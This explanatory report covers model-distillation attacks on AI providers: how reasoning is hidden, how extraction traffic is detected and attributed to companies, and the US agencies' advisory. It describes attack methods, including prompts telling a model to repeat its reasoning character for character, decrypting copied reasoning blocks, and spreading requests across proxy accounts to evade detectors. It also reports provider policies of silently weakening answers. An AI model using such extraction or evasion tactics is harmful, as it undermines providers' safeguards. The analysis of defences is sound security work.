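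These results don't carry over directly to encrypted reasoning, because an attacker can clean up a badly worded answer but not a block it can't decrypt. The argument about assumptions still applies. OpenAI describes the attackers behind its 0.2% figure, who used six models and adapted their methods, but a person with months to work on it may do better than an automated test. Anthropic's estimate is more realistic in one way because it comes from real distillers, but their skill and effort are unknown and can change.

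The findings bear more directly on the advice from the NSA, CISA and FBI that American companies subtly alter their responses when they suspect distillation. An attacker may be able to remove the effect of mild changes, while severe ones give bad answers to legitimate customers whom the provider wrongly suspects and who don't know why the answers are bad. Anthropic has tried something similar. Libon and colleagues cite a March 2026 leak of Claude Code's source code, which showed that Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions.

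### What has to stay visible

In the programmer's session, Claude opens the function that reads dates, adds a line to print a value, runs the test again and changes one comparison. The coding tool has to receive these steps in readable form because the programmer's computer carries them out. A student model trained on the session can learn what to inspect, in what order, and what a good repair looks like. It misses only the explanations for the bug that Claude considered and rejected.

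Hiding the reasoning is therefore a better defence for mathematics than for coding. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be just "204", which teaches a student model very little. A coding session contains pages of useful text even without the reasoning, and coding was a main target of the largest campaigns that Anthropic has described. The student model that Anthropic trained on summaries alone still solved most of the software issues it was given.

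Providers also can't hide explanations that customers need. A programmer who asks why Claude changed a comparison in their code expects a clear answer, and that answer is good training material. Hiding the reasoning trace also doesn't stop developers from using Claude to produce grades, tasks and tests for training, as DeepSeek and Zhipu allegedly did, because customers must be able to read those outputs to use them.

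### Costs for developers and outsiders

Honest developers also edit earlier parts of a conversation. A coding tool may replace 200 old messages with a short summary when the conversation gets too long, or remove a failed attempt that would distract the model. OpenRouter warns that such edits can now cause Fable 5.1 to return an error, and advises developers to write software that only adds to the end of a conversation. The error also depends on which provider serves the request, so the same program may work through one cloud platform and fail through another.

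Anthropic acknowledges that such edits have legitimate uses and supports ways to make some of them. A developer can also have the API drop the affected blocks. The program then keeps running, but Claude may have to redo the lost reasoning while the customer waits and pays for it. Changing models has a similar effect. If a developer switches from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 for an easy step, Opus has to do that step without Fable's reasoning.

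People who want to inspect a model's reasoning lose more when it is hidden. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (patrick, 2026) describes how the blogger opened Claude Code's session logs to read the model's reasoning and found a 600-character signature with no text. patrick says customers can get the full text only under an enterprise agreement, and warns others not to promise anyone an audit trail based on these files. If a coding agent deletes the wrong database, its owner can reconstruct the commands from ordinary logs but has at most a summary of the reasoning behind them.

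Academic researchers have lost a source of data too. A university group that wanted to repeat *s1* with a current closed model would need the provider's permission to see the model's reasoning. To check whether a model's explanations match its reasoning, outside examiners would need the same permission from the company whose model they were examining.

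## Recognising extraction in the traffic

A model's answers have to stay readable, so to protect them a provider must work out which customers are collecting training data. It can look for evidence in a single request, in one account's history and in patterns across many accounts.

### One request

The data-analyst template in Anthropic's February report begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge". A retailer could use that sentence in the prompt for a tool that explains its weekly sales. The retailer and a developer that plans to train on the answer might send the same text, because they differ only in what they do with the answer.

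The wording of a request can suggest extraction. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) quotes a prompt in which the operator tells Claude that a user is inspecting its reasoning trace and that it should repeat its earlier reasoning character for character. Few customers have any use for such a copy. A classifier (a program that sorts requests into categories) can learn to spot this kind of wording, and Anthropic has built detection for attempts to draw out reasoning.

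Most methods of extraction also have innocent uses. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists several such methods, including asking for step-by-step reasoning, having a model criticise or grade someone else's reasoning, and generating synthetic data. It acknowledges that people do all of these for benign reasons, which makes detection hard. For example, a maths teacher wants the full working, and an exam company that uses a model to mark essays wants to know why each one lost marks.

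### One account

The data-analyst prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A retailer with 40 shops might send it 40 times a week, each time with new sales figures, and then ask why sales at the Leeds branch fell on Tuesday. An extraction program might send 30,000 versions in a week, on subjects as varied as sales, hospital waiting times and football results, and never ask a follow-up question.

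The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers to watch how much an account uses compared with what its subscription costs, whether a new account goes straight to its maximum usage, and whether an account's traffic is on the scale of a large company's. Account age also helps, since Anthropic finds the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among new API accounts. However, being new is weak evidence against any particular account because all legitimate customers start with new accounts too.

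### Many accounts

Operators can avoid these checks by spreading their requests across many accounts. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI recorded 16,000 requests using one extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users, on July 24 and 25, 2026. That is an average of about four requests per user over two days, so a usage limit low enough to stop them would also have blocked nearly all other users.

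OpenAI could still connect the requests by their wording. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that a search for related prompts widened the cluster to more than 15,000 users. But people copy prompts from one another, so matching them would also connect thousands of strangers who used a popular one from a forum. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the operators were a single actor.

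The case for extraction is stronger when several kinds of evidence support it. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. A shared payment method is better evidence that accounts are linked than a shared prompt, because unrelated users may send the same prompt but rarely pay with the same card.

Even then, each provider can see only its own part of a campaign. The three agencies say that Chinese developers deliberately divide their requests among several providers and platforms, and that some intermediaries automatically obscure information about the user. They recommend that providers, cloud platforms and routing services compare their findings.

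### Google's campaign of over 100,000 prompts

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Google's Gemini model. One instruction required Gemini to write its thinking in the main language of the user's message. Google believes the operators wanted Gemini to write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the operators hoped to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

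A company in Jakarta might give Gemini the same instruction so that its staff could read the summaries. As with the data-analyst prompt, the number of requests matters more than the wording. Google treats a wide range of questions as a sign of extraction, while Anthropic treats a narrow range as one. Both companies can be right about their own cases, but neither pattern is enough to identify extraction without other evidence.

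Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and reduced the risk. It doesn't say how many of the 100,000 prompts produced full reasoning, or how many legitimate requests the same systems flagged. It attributes extraction attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, without naming anyone. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes the report as a self-assessment that casts Google as both victim and hero. The campaign is good evidence that people attempt extraction on Gemini, but it is hard to judge from Google's account how well the company detects those attempts.

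### Comparing batches of requests

A provider can measure repetition without knowing in advance what an extraction prompt looks like. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, first convert each request into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that requests with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then compare a batch of incoming requests, called a window, with a batch of past requests that the provider believes to be legitimate:

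$$D = \overline{k}(W,W) + \overline{k}(R,R) - 2\,\overline{k}(W,R)$$

Here *k̄* is the average similarity between pairs of requests, taken within the window *W*, within the reference batch *R*, or across the two. If both batches contain the same mix of requests, the three averages are about equal and *D* is close to zero. A thousand variations on the data-analyst prompt resemble one another much more than they resemble ordinary traffic, so *D* rises. The researchers set the alarm level by comparing legitimate batches with each other, so they need no examples of attacks.

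With windows of 1,500 requests, the method raised a false alarm on 0.3% of legitimate windows. It caught every window in which at least a quarter of the requests were extraction, 93.7% of those with a tenth, and 59.0% of those with a twentieth. Detection falls quickly because the expected value of *D* depends on the square of the extraction share, so a window that is one-twentieth extraction has 1/400 of the signal of a pure one. To get down to that share, an operator working alone would have to send 19 ordinary requests for every extraction request, which is expensive, but a proxy's paying customers supply the ordinary requests.

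The method rarely detects extraction in small windows of requests. In a test on five of the 14 pairings of attack and normal traffic, with extraction making up 5% of requests, it flagged 74.4% of windows of 1,500 requests but only 1.2% of windows of 100. At two requests a day, a single account in the OpenAI case would need about two years to fill a window of 1,500, while the 4,000 accounts together sent that many every four and a half hours. A provider therefore has to group the accounts before it can test them properly. An alarm also applies to the whole window, so at a 5% share the provider still has to separate 75 extraction requests from 1,425 others.

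The method can also fail if the reference batch contains extraction requests. When the researchers mixed in enough to make up 5% of the batch, the method raised false alarms on 62.7% of legitimate windows. It caught 0.3% of windows with a 5% extraction share, because these matched the contaminated reference almost perfectly. A provider that has been a target for two years may not have a clean sample of its own traffic.

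Attackers can make extraction harder to detect by choosing requests that look more like normal traffic, but this can make the student model less accurate. In one test on film reviews, it cut detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70% and the student model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. All these results come from published attack methods that use encyclopaedia text, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions. Long coding sessions are very different, and older detectors did badly when the researchers applied them to new kinds of traffic. One, designed for image models, flagged 51.6% of legitimate users and 49.0% of attackers.

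### A cheap screen and a stronger check

Running a powerful classifier on every request takes a lot of compute. In research on jailbreaks, Anthropic describes screening exchanges first with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers Claude already computes while producing its answer. If the probe flags an exchange, a stronger classifier examines the request and answer together and makes the final decision.

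The probe can be wrong fairly often because a wrong flag leads to another check instead of a refusal. An earlier system without this second check increased the computation required by 23.7%. The new system adds about 1%, and in a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

Suppose a lightweight screen catches 95% of extraction requests and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate ones. A stronger check then confirms 95% of the extraction requests it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the legitimate ones. Together they catch about 90% of extraction requests and wrongly block 0.1% of legitimate ones, while the stronger check, which needs more compute, runs on only about 2% of the traffic. Requests that the screen misses never reach the stronger check, so even a perfect second check would catch no more than 95% of extraction requests.

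The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic's distillation classifier also has two stages, though Anthropic may have built it differently. It also addresses a different problem, because a good answer to the data-analyst prompt is harmless in itself, whereas instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever reads them. The Tribune describes the classifier as part of the protection for Claude's reasoning, so it is probably meant mainly to detect attempts to extract that reasoning, which are easier to recognise than extraction in general.

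### How many flags are correct

Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for this classifier, The Straits Times notes. That sounds like near certainty, but it doesn't mean that 99.9% of flags are correct. The share of correct flags also depends on how common extraction is:

$$\text{share correct} = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here *d* is the share of extraction requests that the classifier catches, *f* is its false-positive rate, and *π* is the share of all requests that are extraction. All figures in the table are hypothetical, with *d* at 90% and *f* at 0.1%.

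| Extraction requests | Correct flags per million requests | Wrong flags per million requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. If extraction is rare, a provider that bans an account after a single flag will mostly ban honest customers.

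Nobody outside the companies can say which row is closest to reality, because the providers publish counts of extraction but not of their total traffic. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges over three months come to about 1.6 million a day. If Anthropic handled a hypothetical billion requests a day, Alibaba's share would be about 1 in 600 and roughly 60% of flags would be correct. The share would be much higher among new accounts that pay through the same few cards, so a classifier that looks only at those accounts would be right far more often.

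### Combining flags over an account

A provider can do much better by waiting for more than one flag. Suppose a million accounts send four requests each, and 100 of those accounts send only extraction requests. The classifier has the same error rates as before, and the provider acts only on accounts with at least two flags.

If the errors are independent, an honest account has about a 6 in a million chance of getting two false flags. The provider will act on about six honest accounts and nearly all of the 100 extraction accounts, so about 94% of the accounts it acts on will be extraction accounts. That share was 8% with a single flag per request and extraction equally rare.

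Extraction is easier to detect when an account sends more requests, even if it mixes extraction with ordinary traffic. A legitimate account that sends 1,000 requests will get one false flag on average, and its chance of getting ten or more is about one in nine million. If just 20 of an account's 1,000 requests are extraction, it will get about 19 flags on average, so a provider that acts at ten flags will almost always catch it.

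These calculations fail if a classifier makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose one honest customer in 1,000 uses a template that the classifier always flags, and the other 999 never trigger it. The average false-positive rate is still 0.1%, but 1,000 honest accounts now collect four flags out of four, alongside the 100 extraction accounts. Only about 9% of the accounts with four flags are then extraction accounts. Waiting for more flags doesn't help, because the same honest customers keep getting them.

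A detector's misses can be correlated. A 90% detection rate could mean that each extraction request has a one in ten chance of getting through, or that one template in ten always gets through. An operator who finds such a template can use it for months. Real extraction programs send requests from templates, so it is optimistic to assume that misses are independent. A provider therefore needs kinds of evidence with different weaknesses, such as payment records and timing alongside the text.

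### Four difficult customers

A company that evaluates models commercially can produce traffic much like an extraction operator's. It sends thousands of questions from a fixed set, often several times each, switches to a new model on the day it comes out, and may use Claude to grade other models' answers. It can identify itself to the provider, and its question set is usually small compared with an extraction campaign's. But if it's testing whether providers treat ordinary customers fairly, it may not want the provider to know which account is its own.

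Silent countermeasures are particularly bad for such a company. Willison (2026) describes an outcry in June over a policy in the documentation for Claude Fable 5, under which the model would become less effective, without the user being told, on requests aimed at developing frontier models. WinBuzzer (2026), which presents the policy as a measure against distillation, reports that researchers feared it would distort evaluations. An evaluator whose tests triggered it would have published scores for a deliberately weakened model.

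Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. WinBuzzer reports that Anthropic would instead openly send suspect requests to Claude Opus 4.8. A visible safeguard lets honest customers know that something has gone wrong, but WinBuzzer warns that attackers may find it easier to probe.

A researcher who generates data is even harder to classify. Suppose she asks Claude for 20,000 customer reviews, each labelled by mood. Under the help page on outputs, she may use them to train a sentiment classifier but not a general-purpose chatbot. She could send the same requests for either purpose, or choose between them a month later. A traffic classifier can't determine her purpose from those requests, so the provider has to ask her or guess.

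A provider that looks only at volume may flag legitimate customers who run coding agents. A start-up can reach its usage limit on the first day it connects an agent, run the agent all night and use far more than its subscription fee would buy at API prices. Its requests are also repetitive, because a coding tool sends the same standing instructions each time. The content of the requests is a better sign of legitimate use, since they mostly concern one project and each step follows from the last.

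When a proxy mixes its customers' traffic, a provider can correctly flag an account for extraction even though most of the people using it are doing something else. If the proxy spreads every customer's requests over all its accounts, each account contains some extraction, some homework and code from several unrelated people. That mixture suggests resale, although a large company's shared account can look similar. Banning all the proxy's accounts stops the extraction for a while, but it also cuts off ordinary customers, such as a programmer in Shanghai.

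### Charges for blocked requests

When a classifier blocks a legitimate request by mistake, the customer may get no answer and still have to pay. *Refusals and fallback*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists five categories of request that the company's classifiers can block. Anthropic charges for a request blocked before Claude has written anything if the category is biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, or attempts to make Claude reproduce its internal reasoning. It doesn't charge for such early blocks in the cybersecurity or general categories.

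As of September 2026, Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it chose categories with few false positives. On the same page, it acknowledges that benign machine-learning work can trigger the category for competing models. It also warns that developers commonly trigger the reasoning category by giving Claude a scratchpad to fill in before it answers, or by requesting an output format with a field named "reasoning". Many developers added these only to get better answers.

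False positives would cost customers little if they were spread evenly, but when a customer's own template triggers the block, every request fails. Suppose a request contains 100,000 tokens and the provider charges $5 per million, so each blocked request costs 50 cents. With evenly spread false positives at a rate of 0.1%, a customer who sends 10,000 requests a month would lose about $5. If the template triggers the block, an overnight batch of 2,000 requests would cost $1,000 and return nothing. Blocked requests also count towards the customer's usage limits, and a customer whose requests fall back to another model pays for both attempts when the block falls in a charged category.

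With this charge, an extraction operator that pays for its own access and tries 1,000 wordings to find one that works now pays for the 999 failures too. If it uses a stolen key, the company that owns the key pays. If it uses free credit, the credit runs out sooner and the operator has to buy another account.

### Conversations that never look like extraction

All these methods depend on some difference between extraction and ordinary use. When a reseller merely stores its customers' conversations, there may be no difference to find. A programmer who asks Claude to fix a failing test really wants it fixed, so a classifier is correct to let the request through.

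A more sensitive classifier wouldn't help. If the stored requests have the same content as other customers' requests, a classifier that flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic will also flag 0.1% of the stored requests. Lowering its threshold until it flags 5% of the stored requests would make it flag 5% of everyone else's. Liu and colleagues' method has the same limit, and the stored conversations may already be in the batch the provider uses as its example of legitimate traffic.

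A provider can still look for signs of resale, such as a pool of accounts that shares payment methods or contains an odd mixture of users. These signs show that somebody is reselling access, but not whether the operator keeps the conversations. An app developer or routing service with a valid contract may show none of them.

The provider gets another chance to detect extraction if a developer that buys the conversations sends them back to the provider's model for cleaning or improvement, as Xiaomi allegedly did with its own users' sessions. These requests contain finished conversations and instructions for rewriting them, so they look quite different from a programmer's requests for help. The provider receives no such requests if the buyer does this work with an open model on its own computers.

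## Tracing accounts to an organisation

A provider that has found thousands of accounts collecting training data still has to work out who is behind them. When Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, it is claiming that one operator controlled the accounts, that the operator was a proxy service, that a particular customer of that service sent the requests, and that the customer was acting for Alibaba.

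| Claim | Evidence that supports it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts have one operator | Shared payment cards and login addresses, synchronised activity | Separate operators may have bought accounts from one merchant |
| The operator is a proxy service | Unrelated people's work in one account, a public price list | Staff of a large company can also share an account |
| One customer of the proxy sent these requests | The same template, software or unfinished conversation in several accounts | Strangers copy prompts and use the same tools |
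| The customer acted for a named company | Staff names, internal code, requests from the company's own users | An employee or contractor may be acting alone |

A provider that is 95% sure of each of the four claims, given the ones before it, is only 81% sure of all four. But some evidence supports a later claim without the earlier ones. A request containing a company's unpublished code points to that company whoever runs the account, so a provider can sometimes identify the customer without finding out who owns the proxy.

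### Linking accounts

One way to find accounts with a common operator is to treat each account as a point in a graph and draw a line, or edge, between any two that share a detail. Accounts linked by edges, directly or through other accounts, form a connected component. In this invented example, letters stand for payment cards and login addresses.

| Account | Payment card | Login addresses |
|---|---|---|
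| 1 | P | a |
| 2 | P | b |
| 3 | P | c |
| 4 | Q | c, h |
| 5 | R | h |
| 6 | R | e |

Card P joins accounts 1, 2 and 3, and address c adds account 4. Card R joins accounts 5 and 6. Address h then connects account 4 to account 5, which puts all six in one component.

But suppose h belongs to a residential proxy, which routes its customers' internet traffic through home connections, and 20,000 of the provider's million accounts have used that address. The address then creates about 200 million edges, nearly all between unrelated accounts. If h is removed, the graph splits into two groups, accounts 1 to 4 and accounts 5 and 6.

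A provider should therefore give less weight to an edge when many accounts share the detail it is based on. An account picked at random has a 2% chance of having used address h, but only a 3 in a million chance of having used card P. Even a shared card isn't conclusive, because an account merchant could have used it to open all three accounts and then sold them to two different proxies.

Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards, whose numbers are easy to replace. An operator that gives every account its own card and email address leaves few useful links between them, and the residential proxies add misleading ones. The provider then has to compare how the accounts behave.

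At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of up to about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds. According to Help Net Security, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes continuous use with no idle periods as one sign of such a campaign. Continuous use is good evidence that a program or a group of people is using an account, but it doesn't help to identify them.

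Coding sessions could provide a stronger link between accounts, because each request contains the whole conversation so far. When a proxy moves a session from one account to another, the same long transcript appears in both. Unrelated users might copy the same prompt from a forum, but they are very unlikely to produce the same 40-step debugging session.

### Several customers behind one proxy

Now suppose all six accounts do belong to one proxy, which spreads its customers' requests evenly across them. Developer X sends 3,000 requests, developer Y sends 1,800 and ordinary programmers send 1,200. Each account then carries 500 requests from X, 300 from Y and 200 from the programmers.

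The provider recognises X's extraction template in all six accounts. If it attributes the accounts to X, it will report 6,000 requests, twice the number X sent, because the total will include requests from Y and the programmers. The count will be wrong even though the graph correctly linked the accounts to a single operator. To get the right number, the provider has to sort the requests one by one.

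Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it can tell at least some of a proxy's customers apart. It doesn't say whether it separated all 151 million exchanges by customer or attributed every exchange on some accounts to Alibaba. The second method would make Alibaba's total too high.

Anthropic's figure for Xiaomi covers 20 days in March and April, while its figure for Alibaba covers May to July. The dates suggest that either the accounts had changed customers by the time Alibaba used them, or Xiaomi kept using Claude after the period Anthropic counted.

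A single account can also combine the work of unrelated people. Anthropic investigated an account used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account was registered with a randomly generated email address, and its operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. It was a reseller's relay, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer produced the application in about an hour. If Anthropic had assumed that the account belonged to one person, it would have attributed the other customers' messages to a virologist.

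### From requests to a company

Anthropic was most specific about its methods in February. It said it had compared network addresses, request metadata and "infrastructure indicators", and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It used metadata to trace accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It linked accounts to MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product roadmap.

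Request metadata is information that accompanies a request, such as the name of the software that sent it or a label for the user. Anthropic doesn't say which items it used. As a hypothetical example, a coding tool might send the path of the folder it is working in, which often includes the person's username. If the username is unusual and a Moonshot engineer also uses it on a public profile, the match is strong evidence, but a common username such as "wangwei" could belong to thousands of engineers.

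Operators know about this risk and, according to Help Net Security, remove identifying information from requests. But they can't easily remove it from the work itself. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to develop its internal infrastructure, and SenseTime allegedly used it to write its distillation software, so their requests probably contained code that existed nowhere else. Zhipu's employees switched to models with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic most likely learned why from something they wrote to Claude.

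Requests from a company's own users are stronger evidence still. If thousands of people type questions into Kimi and the same questions reach Claude, somebody with access to the traffic must have forwarded them. Anthropic could test this by sending Kimi a sentence that nobody has written before and searching for it in Claude's logs, but it doesn't say that it has. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi models and other companies sell access to them, so one of those companies could have relayed the requests instead. That is less likely because the system also saved the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it ruled this out.

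Product dates are the weakest of these signs. If a developer releases a model every three months, an unrelated campaign still has a one in three chance of ending in the month before a release. The roadmap adds to the case against MiniMax only because other evidence already pointed to the company.

Reports from other providers can greatly strengthen an attribution if the providers reached their conclusions separately. On February 12, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo about DeepSeek. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that the memo linked some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees. Just Security, a law and policy journal, treats the memo as corroborating Anthropic's announcement and adds that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

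The memo makes it more plausible that DeepSeek's staff also collected Claude's answers, but it concerns OpenAI's models and can't confirm that particular Anthropic accounts were DeepSeek's. OpenAI and Anthropic also share technical indicators. If one company starts its investigation from a list of suspects supplied by the other, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The public evidence varies a great deal between the eight companies that Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies have named.

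| Company | Published link between the traffic and the company | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Metadata that led to specific researchers; requests from its own users | The metadata; how the investigators identified the relay |
| Moonshot | Metadata that matched senior staff; requests from Kimi users | The same |
| MiniMax | Metadata, infrastructure and product dates | What connects the shell company to MiniMax |
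| Xiaomi | Stored sessions of users of its MiMo models | How the investigators ruled out other holders of the sessions |
| Alibaba | A description of its training pipeline and the Qwen models it fed | How the investigators identified the operators as Alibaba's |
| Zhipu | A description of its pipeline and its employees' choice of models | How the investigators identified the employees |
| SenseTime | A description of its pipeline and bought conversations | The vendors; how the investigators learned of the sale |
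| StepFun | A list of models and a period | Any account, request or method |

Only Anthropic has accused Xiaomi and SenseTime, and only the agencies have accused StepFun. A campaign's size does not indicate how well its accuser has documented it. Alibaba's campaign is the largest, but the published evidence linking it to the company is weaker than the evidence linking DeepSeek to its February campaign, which was about a thousandth of the size.

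A match with an employee also doesn't establish that the company was responsible. An engineer at DeepSeek might use a proxy to get help with a personal project, since Anthropic doesn't sell to anyone in China. That explanation is implausible for the September case, in which Anthropic attributed over 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days. A personal project would not need 860,000 requests a day, and an engineer working alone would not normally be able to redirect customers' traffic.

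### OpenAI and Moonshot

OpenAI was more cautious about a campaign it stopped in July 2026. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which it published on September 30, describes activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", a weaker claim than saying someone trained a model on the results. The 16,000 requests OpenAI counted on July 24 and 25 were only attempts at extraction. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI gave no success rate and didn't say which models the operators had targeted.

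In one method, an operator copied the encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to related prompts. According to The Tribune, OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to a single group.

OpenAI has linked the prompts to one another and some of the users to people connected to Moonshot. It hasn't said that those people were acting for the company, or how many of the users they controlled, so the core cluster could be 2% of the total or 80%. Headlines left out most of this caution. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests Moonshot may have used the material for Kimi K3. But the article dates K3's release to July 16, eight days before the peak that OpenAI reported, so K3 could at most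 have learned from the smaller volume of activity in the first half of the month.

Some of that early activity may not have come from distillers either. Tom's Hardware reports that *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper dated August 10, tested similar methods on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, when OpenAI first noticed the campaign. The academics reported their findings to the providers, so OpenAI could presumably recognise their accounts. But if academics and distillers were using related methods in the same weeks, the method alone doesn't show who was behind an account.

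Anthropic's September report gives OpenAI's attribution some support, because it says that Moonshot recovered Claude's reasoning in much the same way. However, Anthropic says that DeepSeek used the same technique, so the similarity narrows the list of candidates but does not identify Moonshot.

OpenAI published very little of its evidence. Its post is unsigned and cites no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot, as Johnson notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). When Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, asked for more, OpenAI declined "for security reasons".

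In a follow-up on November 20, OpenAI said it was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI attributed part of this activity to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. A provider can act against an account because of its behaviour without knowing who owns it, so these weekly totals don't measure DeepSeek's or Moonshot's activity.

### The joint advisory

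The NSA, CISA and FBI go further than either provider in their September 8 advisory. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) calls the advisory more detailed than earlier accusations. That is more accurate than CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, which describes it as adding evidence for them. In their accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the American models each company allegedly used and the skills it wanted, but they publish no account, network address or sample request. They also don't break down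 the billions of tokens among the six companies or explain how they know what the Chinese government knew.

ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes the advisory's indicators of distillation, recommended defences and mapping of the companies' tactics to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A provider can use this material to recognise a campaign, but it is not evidence of who ran one, because any large extraction program would show many of the same signs.

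The only document the agencies cite against DeepSeek is the company's own technical report on V3, the source of its well-known training cost of $5.6 million. The agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. In the report, DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. People who quoted it as the full cost of developing V3 were wrong, but their mistake is not evidence of distillation.

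The lists of models are the easiest part of the advisory to check, because release dates are public. The agencies say DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the 12 models came out after both releases, so they can't have contributed to the original R1 or V3.

DeepSeek kept updating both models, though, and "R1 and V3" could refer to the later versions.

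| Teacher on the agencies' list | Release | First DeepSeek version that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later; more plausibly V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
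| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not the names of OpenAI products. The agencies probably mean GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, although "GPT-4 Mini" could also be GPT-4o mini, released in 2024.

Later versions therefore solve much of the problem, since every teacher model on the list came out before at least one version of V3, but the agencies' dates still don't fit. Sonnet 4.5 falls outside the stated period, and August, when Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out, is late for "mid-2025". R1's May 2025 update also came too early to have been trained on outputs from Grok 4, Opus 4.1, GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5. Most likely, the agencies combined a list of models covering most of 2025 with a period that ended too soon. That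 would be a drafting mistake, and DeepSeek may still have done what they allege. But readers have no account numbers or requests to rely on when the dates are wrong.

Moonshot's list also looks odd. It includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same Google model, and it includes GPT-3, a model from 2020 whose answers had almost no training value in 2025. Lists like these look more like names gathered from software settings or usage records than a careful account of which models' answers were used to train which others. A company's software may offer its engineers 18 models, and engineers who test one haven't necessarily trained on its answers.

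The agencies' most serious claim about Moonshot still concerns Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. When US officials made much the same accusation in July, Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied on X. Shen quotes him as saying that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15, and he joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

Xian's reply counts against the idea that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable, because pretraining a model that large takes much longer than two weeks. K3 could still have had a late round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers, which can take days or less once the data is ready. Xian's starting date may also be too late, since developers were already arguing over Fable's documentation in June. Still, two weeks is little time to collect a significant amount of data, clean it, train on it and test the result, so the claim needs more support than the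 agencies have given.

### The replies

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry defended distillation as a neutral, widely used technique. AP reports that it also accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance, and the embassy in Washington called the American focus on distillation a deliberate attack on China's AI industry.

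DeepSeek and Alibaba are accused of using distillation on other companies' models through false accounts and against the terms of use. The ministry is right that distillation itself is common, and Anthropic agrees, but the quoted statements don't address the accounts.

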